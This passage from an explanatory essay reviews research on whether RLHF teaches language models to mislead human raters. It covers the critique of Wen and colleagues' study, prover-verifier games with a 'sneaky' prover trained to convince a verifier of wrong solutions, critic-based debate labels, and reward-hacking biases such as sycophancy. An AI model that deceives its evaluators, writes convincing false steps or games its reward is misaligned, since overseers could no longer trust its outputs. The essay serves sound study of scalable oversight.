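After examining the code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of the result may come from an unrealistic set-up. During training, the model was given only the opening of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same option almost every time, whatever the question.

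They then fixed the version with general preferences by giving both models the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they went back to shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not fix the other two versions or repeat the tests with people. The programming result may be more reliable, because training cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. But the training also capped the length of the programs, which could itself have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

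Wen and colleagues told the critics that the information was missing by design, since real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. But the original paper didn't mention this and presented the training as standard practice. The critics are probably right that the experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, though they note that it has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

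The human measurements still matter for step-by-step guidance. People accepted many more wrong outputs after the training, and a reward model that has never seen the story is in much the same position as a rater who doesn't know the condition for swapping the order of integrals. Neither can check whether a step is valid, so both can only reward how valid it looks.

### Training solutions to be easier to check

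In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model's solutions easier to check by training it against a much smaller one. The large model, the prover, solved school maths problems in one of two roles. It was rewarded for convincing the small model of right solutions in the helpful role and of wrong solutions in the sneaky role. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

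In the helpful role, the model gets a higher reward for any correct solution than for any wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. Among correct solutions, more convincing ones get higher rewards. Applied to the two ways of justifying the swap, this rule would favour the correct argument and then train the model to write it less awkwardly.

People with limited time took part in the tests but not in the training. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful solutions more accurately and the sneaky ones less accurately. Training the large model only to get right answers had made its solutions harder for people to judge. Small models and people therefore seem to find similar things convincing, which helps when a solution is meant to be understood and harms when it is meant to deceive.

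The researchers needed problems with known answers to decide which solutions to reward, so the method would not directly help with a derivation that nobody has done before. It also made the model less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the loss at about 20 points, with accuracy at 60% compared to 80% when the model was trained for correctness alone.

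Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the answer. In their tests with a small model, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a model trained in the original way. The rewritten solutions became shorter and better structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check.

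A rewritten solution does not have to describe how the solver found its answer, but as with any reasoning trace, that matters little if the reader can verify every line. But if the solver's answer is wrong, a rewrite that keeps it must contain a false step, and a clear layout may make a hurried reader less likely to look for the error.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

Giving the judge more help might also produce better labels. Elasky and colleagues designed their critic experiment to find out whether it would let a weak judge label a stronger model's solutions more accurately. The judge saw the solution alone, the solution with a defence by the model that wrote it (a consultancy), or the solution with both that defence and a critic's opinion.

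In the three pairs of models where the critic improved on consultancy, the critic itself scored higher than a judge who saw only the solution. Judges who read the critic's opinion scored within three points of the critic, which suggests that they also did better than they would have with the solution alone. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second defender did not bring the same benefit, so the benefit did not come simply from more text or computation. The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered, as a simpler version cut the gain in one pair from 14 points to 7.

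The critic helped mainly by reducing false acceptances. Elasky and colleagues consider these more important in training than false rejections, because rewarding a bad answer reinforces bad reasoning, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

Such an improvement might still not be enough. Suppose a critic lowered approval of the wrong version in the earlier calculation from 80% to 70%. Raters would still approve it more often than the right version, which they approve 60% of the time. After ten rounds, the model would write the wrong version 54% of the time instead of 82%. To reverse the trend, the critic would have to bring approval of the wrong version below 60%, or help raters recognise that the awkward argument is correct.

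Elasky and colleagues did not train a model on the labels. A model trained on them might find arguments that fool both the critic and the judge.

### What is known about current models

*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes RLHF as still a popular way to control how language models behave. It lists overlong answers, overconfidence and sycophancy among the biases that reward hacking may cause. But developers combine human ratings with automatic checks and ratings by other models, so it is hard to trace a finished model's habit to any one of these sources.

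The leading laboratories have not published how many of their current step labels come from people, which kinds of incorrect steps their raters tend to miss, or whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to spot. The experiments with people described here used models from 2024 or earlier, and Wen and colleagues' experiments used small ones. Current models make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but that doesn't show whether people would notice the remaining ones.

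A laboratory could measure this by planting known false steps among the ones its raters see, and by having people judge the model's real errors before and after training. Lightman and colleagues partly did the first. They screened labellers on 30 test questions, admitted those who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time, and mixed in more test questions as the work went on. But researchers can plant only the kinds of mistake they recognise themselves, so the test won't reveal a blind spot they share with their raters.
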